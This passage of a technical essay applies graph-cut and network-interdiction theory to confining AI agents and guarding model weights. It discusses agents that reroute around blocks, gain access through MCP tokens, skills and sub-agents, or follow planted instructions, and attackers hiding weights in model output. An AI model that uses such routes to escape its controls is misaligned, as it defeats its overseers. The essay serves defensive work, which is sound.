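For graphs with directed links, such as access graphs, *Modeling DDoS Attacks by Generalized Minimum Cut Problems* (Duan, Jafarian and colleagues, 2014) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a cut that costs at most c log n times the lowest possible cost, where n is the number of nodes and c > 0 is some constant. The theorem is about keeping the protected node from reaching the others, so applying it to an agent requires reversing every link.

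The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing a collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element. In the agent's network, the route to the permitted service passes through one stage for each element. Each stage has a parallel branch for each set that contains its element. Every branch also leads to the protected resource, through a link shared by all the branches for the same set. Removing that link adds the same weight as choosing the set.

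The company must leave at least one branch open at every stage to keep a route to the service, and it must remove the shared link behind each open branch. The removed links correspond to sets that together cover every element. Closing the other branches costs very little, so the cheapest cut gives the cheapest cover.

A company may also want to let the agent reach the resource only through one link that it can monitor, which is called network diversion. In the example network, removing W→D for 2 forces every remaining route to use C→D, where the company could inspect each query. According to Duan and colleagues, even deciding whether a diversion exists is NP-complete in general when links are directed. For undirected links, *The Parameterized Complexity Landscape of Two-Sets Cut-Uncut* (2024) described the difficulty as "widely open". *Planar Network Diversion* (2025) gives a polynomial-time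 algorithm for undirected networks that can be drawn without crossing links.

Another option is to treat the access worth keeping as a preference. *Security Decisions for Cyber-Physical Systems based on Solving Critical Node Problems* (Otto, Grüttemeier and Specht, 2024) considers a factory network under attack in which staff can isolate only a few devices. The method first minimises the number of connected pairs that include an attacked device, then breaks ties by keeping as many connections between healthy devices as possible. In one example, isolating two devices, one of them healthy, reduced the number of connected pairs that included an attacked device from 21 to 3. This problem is also NP-hard, but the method suits an emergency in which the company can't name in advance every connection it needs.

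### Several agents with different permissions

When agents have different permissions, the company needs a multicut, which separates each agent from the resources it must not reach. Suppose the example network has a second agent, B, with a link B→G of weight 4. Agent A must not reach the database, and B must not reach the document store. The minimum cut for A alone has weight 7 and the one for B alone has weight 4, for a total of 11. Removing G→W, P→C and G→C separates both pairs with a total weight of 10, because G→W lies on routes from both agents.

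The cut with the lower total also removes A's access to the document store, because a multicut only has to separate the listed pairs and may break any other connection. If A must keep that access, the lowest possible total is 11 again.

A multiway cut separates each node in a chosen group from the others in that group. A company might want one for agents that work for different clients and must not influence one another. When links are directed, finding a minimum multiway cut is NP-hard even for two agents, because the cut has to block paths in both directions.

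Computing a minimum cut for each pair and removing all of these cuts always separates every pair. For k pairs, the total weight of the removed links is at most k times that of a minimum multicut, because the multicut also separates each pair and so weighs at least as much as that pair's minimum cut. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) lists better methods for some cases, including one for directed multiway cut that stays within a factor of 2 of the minimum. For directed multicut, the greatest total flow between the pairs can be much smaller than the weight of the minimum multicut, so the max-flow min-cut theorem no longer provides a simple check that a cut is minimum.

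A gateway that identifies which agent made each request can make the problem easier. The engineer can draw a separate gateway node for each agent, so that blocking a tool for B leaves A's access intact. But if the services behind the gateway can't distinguish between the agents' requests, the agents' routes merge again at those services.

### Trials on company networks

Dunagan and colleagues had to handle both shared controls and necessary access when they tested Heat-ray. Their graph covered eight and a half days of logins in March 2007 and had 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 links. They wanted to protect ordinary desktops as well as a few valuable servers, so they had no single resource to separate. They used a sparsest cut, which compares the total weight of the removed links with the number of pairs of machines they separate. Finding the best such cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximated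 it.

Nobody could set the weights of 4.5 million links by hand, so Heat-ray estimated them from the proposals an administrator accepted or refused, and updated them after each round. It also proposed removing links in groups, such as all of a security group's administrator rights, because administrators often wanted to change a whole group at once.

Over ten rounds, Heat-ray proposed 9,000 changes, and 1,745 of them met guidelines meant to let people continue their work. The process took less than three hours. Dunagan and colleagues took random samples of 1,000 machines and counted those from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. The number fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth. Simpler rules, which targeted large security groups and powerful accounts, left more than 240 such machines.

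Some of the accepted changes replaced access instead of just removing it. Several automated scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, so an attacker who took over any of those machines could use the account on all the others. The scripts could instead use a temporary account on each machine, and converting one script took fewer than 20 lines of code. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number of remaining machines could be reduced from 41 to zero, because administrators have to log in somewhere.

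*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* studies a version in which the only target is the highest-level administrator account in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on Windows networks. The test network was artificial, with 5,997 nodes and 18,795 links. An attacker started from one of five randomly chosen nodes and took the shortest open path, with a 5% chance of failure at each step. The defender could block ten links, chosen from the roughly one-fifth that were blockable.

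Blocking the best set of ten links reduced the attacker's average chance of success to 0.308. A greedy method, which repeatedly blocked the link that helped most on its own, left it at 0.483. Greedy methods do badly when two links can replace each other, because blocking only one achieves little and the method may never block both. Finding the best set is hard in general, but it was manageable on a network of this shape, where the exact method took about five and a half seconds per trial. Most of these graphs are close to trees, and only 339 of the 5,997 nodes could reach the target.

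Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, limited an attacker's movement without removing any user's access. They split user accounts, giving a person one account for some machines and another for the rest, so an attacker who took over one account could use it on only some of that person's machines. They tested this on records from a large company with 5,863 users, 4,474 machines and 8,413 permissions for a user to access a machine. Moving 15% of these permissions to new accounts cut the share of machines an attacker could reach to nearly a third of its original value. The most effective way of choosing which permissions to move also created the most new accounts. For an AI agent, the split would help only if the agent never held the credentials for both accounts at once.

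In a second test, Chen and colleagues used recorded attacks on a network of 2,010 machines. Strengthening security on less than 1.5% of the links reduced the attacker's reach from nearly all the machines to about 10%. The test counted each of the 2,001 recorded attack paths as stopped if it used a strengthened link. A live attacker could have tried another route, so an agent that looks for other routes would probably reach more than 10% of the machines.

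## What capacity measures, and what rerouting does to a partial cut

A complete cut may cost too much or remove access that people need, so the company may settle for a partial cut, which removes some links but leaves at least one path open. In the example network, removing P→C and G→C closes the agent's two routes through the build server but leaves the one through the document store. Whether this is worth doing depends on the harm the company wants to prevent and on whether the agent will look for the remaining route. To judge the harm, the company needs to know how much data the open path can carry, which removal costs don't measure.

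### Removal cost and throughput

Every link has a removal cost and a throughput, the amount of data it can carry per second. The two needn't be related. A slow link can have a high removal cost because the finance department depends on it, while a fast link may have no users. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) therefore gives each link a separate number for each quantity.

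If the capacities are throughputs instead of removal costs, the maximum flow is the highest rate at which data can get from one end to the other. A complete cut stops all data whichever numbers the company used to find it, but one calculated from throughputs can cost more than necessary. Suppose the numbers in the example are throughputs and every link costs 1 to remove. A minimum cut calculated from the throughputs removes P→C, G→C and W→D at a cost of 3, although removing W→D and C→D would cost only 2.

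The same confusion can lead the company to think a partial cut has dealt with more of the problem than it has. Suppose the numbers are removal costs, and the company has spent 5 of the 7 it needs for the minimum cut by removing P→C and G→C. If each link on the remaining route carries a gigabit per second, an intruder could still copy a terabyte over that route in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

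### Counting the bits that a program leaks

Throughput can also measure how much of a secret gets out. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, used a minimum cut to bound how many bits of secret input a program reveals in its output. Their tool, Flowcheck, builds a graph from a run of the program. The nodes are operations, the links are the values that pass between them, and each link's capacity is the number of bits in its value. The maximum flow from the secret input to the public output is an upper bound on the number of bits that run reveals.

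A program that compares a 64-bit password with a guess and prints "yes" or "no" has a minimum cut of 1, because all 64 bits enter the comparison but only one bit comes out. Taint tracking, a simpler method, marks everything the program computes from the secret, so it would show that the output depends on the password but not how little the output reveals. The bound applies to each run, so it rises to a thousand bits for someone who can run the program a thousand times.

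Programs often copy values, and counting each copy as new information would make the bound too high. The graph avoids this by using node splitting again, sending each value through a single link with capacity equal to the value's size in bits before the copies separate. A program can also reveal a secret without copying any of it, by executing different instructions depending on the secret's value. A choice between two branches can reveal one bit, so it gets a link with a capacity of 1.

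### Why copying does not beat the cut

The max-flow min-cut theorem assumes that what enters a node leaves it in the same amount, but a server can receive one file and send copies of it over three links. Even so, information can't cross a network faster than the minimum cut allows. Information theorists call this limit the cut-set bound. According to *Cut-Set Bounds on Network Information Flow* (2013), it is identical to the maximum-flow bound when the links are free of errors.

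Any division of the nodes that puts the secret on one side and the thief on the other limits what the thief can learn, because everything the thief learns has to cross the links between the sides. If those links have a total throughput of c bits per second, at most ct bits cross in t seconds, and ct bits can take at most 2^(ct) different values. If there are more possible secrets than that, at least two produce the same bits, and no computation on the thief's side can tell them apart. Copying data on either side doesn't increase the number of bits that can cross. The division with the lowest throughput sets the limit.

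Tolerating some errors does not help the thief either. *Strong Converses Are Just Edge Removal Properties* (2017) shows that when the sending rate is above the bound, the probability of error approaches 1 exponentially fast as the message gets longer. However, the capacity must include every way of sending a bit. If a sender can also encode data in the timing of its messages, a figure based only on their contents is too low.

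Copying does matter when several receivers want the same data. Suppose two receivers each want the bits a and b. The first already has a, the second already has b, and a shared link can carry one more bit to both. Sending a or b helps only one of them, but if the link carries a 0 when a and b are equal and a 1 when they differ, both receivers can work out the bit they lack. Ahlswede, Cai and colleagues proved in *Network information flow* (2000) that a source can send the same data to all its receivers at the rate of the smallest of their separate minimum cuts if the nodes combine data in this way. Two cooperating agents may therefore each receive a full copy of a file at that rate, and a company shouldn't assume that they must split the throughput.

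### What a rate limit protects

If the weights in the example are megabits per second, and each connection can carry data equally fast in both directions, data can flow from the database to the agent at up to 7 megabits per second. Blocking P→C and G→C lowers this maximum by 71%, to 2 megabits per second, and leaves the route through the document store open.

| What gets through | Size in bits | Time at 7 Mb/s | Time at 2 Mb/s |
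|---|---|---|---|
| A command that deletes a table | 160 | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.08 milliseconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.13 milliseconds |
| 100,000 customer records of 200 bytes | 160 million | 23 seconds | 80 seconds |
| One terabyte of data | 8 trillion | 13 days | 46 days |

Every transfer now takes three and a half times as long, but only the terabyte transfer takes long enough for anyone to notice and intervene. A rate limit is useful when the harm grows with the amount of data and the transfer takes longer than detection and response. It does almost nothing against the theft of a key or password, or against a command that changes or deletes records. The customer records are also too small for a limit of 2 megabits per second to protect. Making their theft take 30 days would require a limit of about 62 bits per second, which is too slow for almost any legitimate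 use. For these harms, the company needs a complete cut or a control that inspects what passes through.

A recipient who already knows a lot may also need very little data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small language model ask a larger one ten yes/no questions about a problem and then revise its answer. With only those ten bits from the larger model, the small one solved 7% to 72% of the problems that only the larger model had solved before, depending on the test.

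Much of this improvement did not come from the ten bits, though. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23% of these failures with the larger model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a harder mathematics competition, it corrected 7% with the larger model's answers and 11% with its own. Passwords and keys are clearer examples of valuable secrets that take up few bits.

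### Upload limits for model weights

Rate limits suit the weights of a large language model, the numbers produced by training, because they are among an AI company's most valuable secrets and can take up a terabyte. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced preliminary limits on the outgoing bandwidth of the systems that hold model weights, which it describes in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of the system would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

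Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, would limit the total amount of data that ever leaves the servers. If the limit is smaller than the weights, attackers can't upload a full copy even if they control every machine inside. But the servers also have to send out the model's answers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. If it produces a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) over its lifetime, at about 17 bits each, its answers take up about two terabytes, so a limit high enough to allow them would also allow a full copy of the weights.

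The proposal is therefore to compress the answers. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, runs both inside and outside the protected servers and predicts what the stronger model will write. Only the information needed to correct its predictions has to leave the servers. In the optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token, so a trillion tokens need 12.5 gigabytes, or 1/80 of the size of the weights. If the stronger model produced a hundred trillion tokens, the answers would need 1.25 terabytes, which is more than the weights, and the limit would no longer rule out the theft.

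Redwood Research's post identifies the ratio of tokens to parameters as the main uncertainty. It estimates a 25% chance that the scheme would fairly cheaply stop theft by attackers who don't physically enter the building, and a 60% chance that it would be at least a useful line of defence. An attacker inside the data centre could still run the model there without copying it.

Companies often compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to run them, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that a thief can compress them much further. If the thief can shrink a terabyte tenfold, the 46 days in the example become less than five.

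A limit on volume also doesn't stop an attacker from hiding the weights inside ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the model really produced the text. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value. A separate server can repeat the calculation with the same value and flag answers that the unaltered model would have been very unlikely to give. Because of small differences between computers, the two results don't always match, so the check has to tolerate some mismatch, and an attacker can hide data only within that margin.

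On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Unlike a plain rate limit, the check lowers the capacity for hidden data while leaving the capacity for real answers almost unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that an attacker could take a small part of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at once. A limit on each server is therefore not enough, and the company has to limit the total rate across all of them.

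### When a complete cut defeats rerouting

A complete cut keeps the agent from the resource regardless of the routes it tries, provided that four premises hold:

1. The map contains every link that the agent could use.
2. No new link appears after the company calculates the cut.
3. Every control and every node behaves as the map assumes.
4. One snapshot of the network describes the whole period.

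In the proof, the agent starts with no influence over any node on the resource's side. To influence one for the first time, it would have to use a link that leads there from its own side. The company has removed every such link on the map, and the premises rule out any others, so the agent can never influence a node on the resource's side.

This argument holds however the agent chooses its steps, even if it knows the whole network and tries every remaining path a million times. Rerouting means choosing another path among links that already exist, so it breaks none of the four premises. Once the company removes P→C, G→C and W→D from the example network, the agent can use the package proxy, the gateway and the document store in any order, but none of them leads any further.

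Greater skill helps the agent only if it lets the agent make one of the premises false or exploit one that is already false. The map may omit an old connection, the agent may find a password that opens a new one, a faulty gateway may let a forbidden request through, or a nightly backup may open a link that did not exist when the engineer drew the map. After a breach, the company should find out which premise failed, because a new minimum cut calculated from the same faulty map would fail again.

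Even if all four premises hold, they give no such guarantee for a partial cut, because a path remains and the agent can find it just by rerouting.

### Choosing a partial cut on a limited budget

Operations researchers use the term "network interdiction" for choosing a partial cut. A defender removes links within a budget, and an evader then makes the best use of those that remain. R. Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) covers the version where the evader sends as much flow as possible through the remaining network and the defender tries to keep that maximum low. Researchers have since applied interdiction to smuggling, epidemics and computer security. Bhuiyan, Nandi and colleagues apply it to attack graphs in *Minimizing Expected Maximum Risk from Cyber-Attacks with Probabilistic Attack Success* (2016). They look for "partial cut-sets" between an intruder's starting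 points and the critical assets, given a cost for each link and a limited budget.

Finding the best partial cut is much harder than finding a minimum complete cut. Wood proved that the problem is strongly NP-complete, which means it remains hard even when all the numbers are small. It is still hard if every link takes the same resources to remove. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) mentions a polynomial-time method for networks that can be drawn without crossing links, but access graphs may not have that form.

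The example network shows one source of the difficulty. Suppose the numbers are throughputs and the company can remove only one link. The best choice within the minimum cut is P→C, which lowers the maximum rate from 7 to 4. Removing C→D, which isn't in the minimum cut, lowers the rate to 2. The company therefore can't just remove links from the minimum cut until the money runs out. It has to consider the links of every cut, and the number of cuts grows exponentially with the size of the network.

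Royset and Wood speed up the search by setting an exchange rate between the two numbers on each link. Let u be a link's throughput, r its removal cost, and λ the throughput the company would leave open to save one unit of cost. Each link in a cut then adds a penalty of u if the company leaves it open or λr if the company removes it. An ordinary minimum-cut calculation, with min(u, λr) as the capacity of each link, finds the plan with the lowest total penalty.

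If every removal costs 1 and λ is 4, the lowest total in the example is 6, which comes from removing C→D (a penalty of 4) and leaving W→D open (a penalty of 2). With λ below 2, the method removes two links and stops all flow. With λ above 5, it removes none. Repeating this for different values of λ gives many of the best trade-offs between cost and remaining flow, but it can miss some. Royset and Wood find those by searching through cuts that are close to the minimum. Their algorithm ran 10 to 100 times as fast as one that used standard software for this step.

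### Evaders that react and evaders that do not

In these models, the evader knows which links are gone and picks the best remaining path. *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage* (2011) calls such evaders reactive. Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, considered the opposite extreme, an evader whose habits stay the same whatever the defender does. Their example is a gang of bank robbers who don't know where the police have set up roadblocks and have no time to work out the best escape route. At each junction, the robbers choose a road with fixed probabilities, and the police place a limited number of roadblocks to make capture as likely as possible.

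This problem is also NP-hard, but it is submodular: each additional roadblock adds no more to the chance of capture than it would have added earlier, because some of the robbers it would stop have already met another roadblock. A greedy method that always adds the most useful roadblock is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible chance of capture. In the hardest test, it reached 75% of the optimum in under ten seconds, while the exact solver took almost ten hours. Gutfraind and colleagues note that the proof fails if the evader reacts, because the chance of taking one path can then depend on roadblocks elsewhere.

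A plan based on past traffic can fail completely if the agent reroutes. Suppose yesterday's logs record 100 times the agent's actions reached the database: 60 through the package proxy, 30 through a build job and 10 through the document store. If removing a link costs its original weight and the budget is 5, removing P→C and G→C blocks the most of this traffic. The table shows the effect of removing the links of the minimum cut one after another, and its last column uses the original weights as throughputs.

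| Links removed | Yesterday's traffic blocked | Can an agent that reroutes reach D? | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Yes | 7 Mb/s |
| P→C | 60% | Yes | 4 Mb/s |
| P→C, G→C | 90% | Yes | 2 Mb/s |
| P→C, G→C, W→D | 100% | No | 0 |

If the agent keeps to its usual routes, each removal achieves less than the one before. If it reroutes, it can still get through after the first two removals, and only the third shuts it out. A company that stops at 90% because the last tenth seems unimportant has therefore spent 5 and only slowed the connection. Spending another 2 would have closed it.

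The roadblock model is also too favourable to the defender because a robber who meets a roadblock is caught, while an agent whose tool call fails usually gets only an error message. Suppose the agent never learns and keeps choosing among the three routes with yesterday's frequencies. With P→C and G→C blocked, each attempt still has a 10% chance of success. The agent needs ten attempts on average to get through, and has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The blocks would be much more effective if the first refusal stopped the agent and alerted a person.

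An agent that runs the same few tool calls every night and stops at the first error is close to the unreactive case. Other agents start without knowing the network and discover other routes as their calls fail. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the evader is uncertain about the network and the defender knows more. Gutfraind and colleagues knew of little evidence on how well either extreme describes real evaders. Anthropic has found that its more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions, so it is safer to assume that an agent will reroute.

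### Learning from the routes an agent takes

A defender without a full map can learn it by watching the evader. In a model by Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré, the defender starts each round by blocking up to k of the links it knows about, for that round only. The evader then takes the shortest open path, which reveals the links on that path and their lengths. If the defender always blocks the known links whose loss would lengthen the evader's path most, it eventually does as well as a defender who knew the whole network from the start. Their paper *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning* extends the model to other problems.

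This result depends on the evader always taking the shortest path. In *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018) tested an evader that plans two rounds ahead and sometimes takes a longer path to avoid revealing a useful one. Over ten rounds on one type of random network, with ten links blocked per round, this evader had a lower total path length than the short-sighted one in 62% of cases and a higher one in 24%. With only one link blocked per round, the two did equally well in 94% of cases. Concealment therefore helps most against a defender with the resources to exploit what it learns. In both versions, the defender can't block enough links in a round to form a complete cut, so the evader always gets through and the defender can only force it onto longer paths.

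The defender may also be unable to see the whole path. In *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback*, the defender learns only the path's total weight. A company is in a similar position if its logs record a query to the database but not the package or build job that caused it.

Learning this way is dangerous when a single breach does serious harm. Suppose the company in the example has no map, but can trace each breach afterward and permanently removes one link in response. If the agent goes first through the package proxy, then through a build job and finally through the document store, the company might remove P→C, G→C and W→D in turn. It would then have the minimum cut, but only after the agent had reached the database three times.

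## Links created by the agent's own actions

The minimum cut in the example network protects the database only while no new link joins the cut's two sides. Agents often add links during ordinary work, without breaking any rule. The company therefore has to know which new links would reopen a path, and it would help to predict them before choosing what to cut.

### Ordinary ways to add a link

An agent can create a link by connecting a new tool. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied can install skills, which are packages of instructions that may include their own programs, and can change their own code. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. A connected tool can also gain new functions later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a running server announce a changed list of tools to every connected client. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access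 Control for Agentic AI*, cite a measurement of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, 41% of which offered tools without any authentication.

An agent can also receive a credential. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules recommend that software acting for a user request a new token when a server refuses a request because the agent's access token doesn't cover it. The token request should include the missing permissions and all those requested earlier, so permissions accumulate as the agent works.

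An agent can gain credentials through the resources it orders. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that the same permitted call to a cloud provider can return either a server with read access for one task or a server whose identity gives it much broader access. The payment and delivery records may be identical in both cases. Amazon's cloud service partly addresses this by requiring separate permissions to start a server and to give it a particular role.

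Starting a sub-agent adds a node as well as links. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what the sub-agents of three coding agents could do. In two of them, Codex and OpenCode, every type of sub-agent had as much authority as its parent. Such a sub-agent can't reach anything its parent can't, but it is another node from which new links can start.

Finally, an agent can ask a person or another agent to act for it. An employee who runs a database query at the agent's request gives it a path to the database as long as the employee keeps agreeing. Frequent approval prompts are a weak barrier. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permissions for MCP tools, describes "consent fatigue", in which people click "Allow" by reflex or grant permanent access to stop the prompts.

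A planted instruction can trigger any of these steps. Surapani and colleagues note that an instruction that makes the agent extend its own access does more damage than one that causes a single forbidden action, because the wider access lasts for the rest of the session.

### Which new links restore access

After a cut, the agent can still reach some nodes, and some nodes can still reach the resource. The first group includes the agent itself, and the second includes the resource. No node is in both groups, since a shared node would give the agent a path to the resource. A single new link restores access if and only if it runs from a node in the first group to a node in the second.

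After a cut, a new link reopens a path to the resource if and only if it runs from a node the agent can still reach to a node that can still reach the resource. Any such link completes a path. Conversely, a reopened path must use the new link, because the cut blocks every path without it. The agent can therefore reach the link's start, and the link's end can reach the resource.

In larger networks, some nodes may belong to neither group. A link to one of these nodes doesn't restore access on its own, but it adds the node to the first group, and a second link may then complete a path. So the company has to update both groups after every change.

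In the example network, the minimum cut leaves four nodes that the agent can reach and two that can reach the database. A link from any of the four to either of the two would restore access, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 possible links. Three of these are the links that the cut removed, which could return if someone reversed the change. The other five never existed: A→C, A→D, P→D, G→D and W→C. The table compares this cut with the cuts next to the database and next to the agent.

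| Links removed | Weight | Within the agent's reach | Able to reach D | Pairs that would restore access | Pairs that never had a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P→C, G→C, W→D | 7 | A, P, G, W | C, D | 8 | 5 |
| W→D, C→D | 9 | A, P, G, W, C | D | 5 | 3 |
| A→P, A→G | 10 | A | P, G, W, C, D | 5 | 3 |

Today's minimum cut can therefore be more exposed to new links later than a larger cut would be. The difference grows with the size of the network. With 1,000 nodes, a cut that splits them evenly leaves 250,000 pairs that a new link could connect across the cut, while a cut that separates only the agent or the resource from the rest leaves 999.

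These counts illustrate the idea on an invented network and are not an established measure of risk. They treat every pair as equally likely to gain a link, but one password in a shared document may matter more than all the other possibilities together. Still, the cut at the database has an advantage that doesn't depend on the counts. Every link that could restore access ends at D, so the company can watch for all of them by checking which programs and accounts log in to that one machine.

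New nodes can change how the cuts compare, because each sub-agent adds as many pairs as there are nodes that can reach the database. With two sub-agents, the minimum cut leaves 12 pairs, the cut at the database leaves 7, and the cut at the agent leaves 15. Cutting next to the agent is therefore a poor choice if the agent can start sub-agents with their own network access.

### Why no general test can predict every new link

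Access-control theory studies the closely related question of whether a user or program could ever gain a particular right, given the present permissions and the rules for changing them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so one program can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it. The table contains the same information as an access graph with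 labelled links, and a command corresponds to a tool call that changes the graph.

A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would put that right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Almost every useful system is unsafe by this definition, because owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting the subjects that the owner trusts not to pass the right on. For an agent, this means asking what could happen if the administrators added no links themselves.

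The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any such machine with a table of rights:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
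2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that replaces these rights with new ones.
4. When the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine enters that state. A program that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no program can do.

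The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If no command can create anything, the table has a finite number of possible states, so an algorithm can answer the question. But the problem is then as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, so an exact answer probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change to the table, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard that case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

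According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo showed that the general question remains undecidable when rights, subjects and objects can't be deleted, even if each command checks at most two conditions. Limiting each command to one condition makes it decidable.

A company may still be able to answer the question for its own network. Harrison and colleagues compare this with programming languages, where no method can detect ambiguity in every grammar but designers can prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. The result means that a company can't allow arbitrary rules for creating links and expect a program to work out the consequences. It has to choose rules simple enough to analyse.

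### The take-grant rules

The take-grant model is a well-studied example of such rules. Its links carry labels such as read, write, take and grant. Some nodes are active, like a person or a program, and others are passive, like a file. In Bishop's statement of the model, an active node x can change the graph in four ways:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can give itself any right that y has over a third node.
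- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over a third node.
- Create: x can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its rights over another node.

An agent that can read the credentials stored on a server has something like the take right over that server, since it can use the server's permissions. An agent that can edit a colleague's configuration to add its own credentials has something like the grant right. The create rule covers new files, cloud servers and sub-agents.

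Permissions can also move against the direction of a link. Suppose x has the take right over y and access to the database. The take rule doesn't let y copy that access from x, but y can still get it if both cooperate. First, y creates a new node v and holds the take and grant rights over it. Then x copies y's grant right over v and uses it to give v the database access, which y takes from v. Similarly, one agent could leave an access token for another in a shared folder.

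Bishop calls a group of active nodes joined by take or grant links in either direction an "island". Any member can obtain any right that another member has. Certain patterns of take and grant links, called bridges, carry rights from one island to another through passive nodes. To decide whether x can ever gain a right over y, an algorithm looks for a chain of islands and bridges that joins x to a node that already has the right. The chain may also include a few passive nodes at either end.

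Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a test that takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules allow any number of new nodes. Unlimited creation was essential to the undecidability proof, but this model can handle it because its rules for passing on rights are so restricted.

The test assumes that every active node cooperates. Even machines that the company controls can cooperate with the agent, as a build server does when it runs the agent's code, regardless of what its administrator wants. A bigger difficulty is translating real permissions into take and grant. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that, with suitable extensions, the model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems, though it was written long before AI agents existed.

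### Computing every link the rules allow

To find a cut, the company needs the closure, the graph containing every link that the rules could ever add. Testing one right at a time doesn't produce this graph. *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) explains how to compute it. The computation can ignore the remove rule because no rule requires a right to be absent, so giving up a right never makes another action possible. It also needs only one new node for each active node, because the active node can give itself every right over the new one and a second would add nothing.

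The procedure has five steps:

1. Let each active node create one new node with every right over it.
2. Put all the take and grant links on a list.
3. Pick a link from the list and check, together with the links next to it, whether the take or grant rule would add a right that isn't yet in the graph.
4. Add any such right to the graph and to the list.
5. Delete the link just checked from the list, and repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

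The procedure must end because the number of nodes at most doubles and each pair of nodes can gain only a few rights. For V nodes, it takes at most about V⁴ steps. For 1,000 nodes, that is up to a trillion steps, which a modern processor can complete in less than an hour. For 100,000 nodes, the bound is 10²⁰ steps, which is too many to run, so a large company would have to group its machines or test only the most important rights.

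The same idea works with other rules, provided that the number of nodes is limited and access only grows. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik introduced this assumption in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* to make attack graphs smaller. They assume that nothing an attacker does interferes with any later step. Their program starts with the initial facts, such as which machines can connect to each other. It then repeatedly adds every fact that one more attack step can make true, until there is nothing new to add.

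This reduces the complexity from exponential to polynomial. Jha and colleagues' attack graph of nearly 6,000 nodes would have at most 229 nodes in this form, one for each fact.

The assumption isn't strictly true. One kind of attack relays traffic through an intermediate machine and occupies one of its ports, so another relay can't use that port. Ammann and colleagues argue that a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth between the two relays, so treating both as available is reasonable. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from training sessions for penetration testers and had found none where the assumption was less plausible than in this example. They don't model the possibility that defenders catch the attacker partway through.

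The assumption fits agents because MCP tokens accumulate permissions. Tokens also expire and administrators close accounts, but ignoring these losses only means that the closure may include links that no longer exist. Ignoring them is a mistake, however, if losing one link can create another. Suppose a backup server gains access to the database whenever the main server is offline, and the agent can switch the main server off. Because this rule depends on something being absent, the company should put the backup server's link in the graph from the start.

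### Cutting the closure

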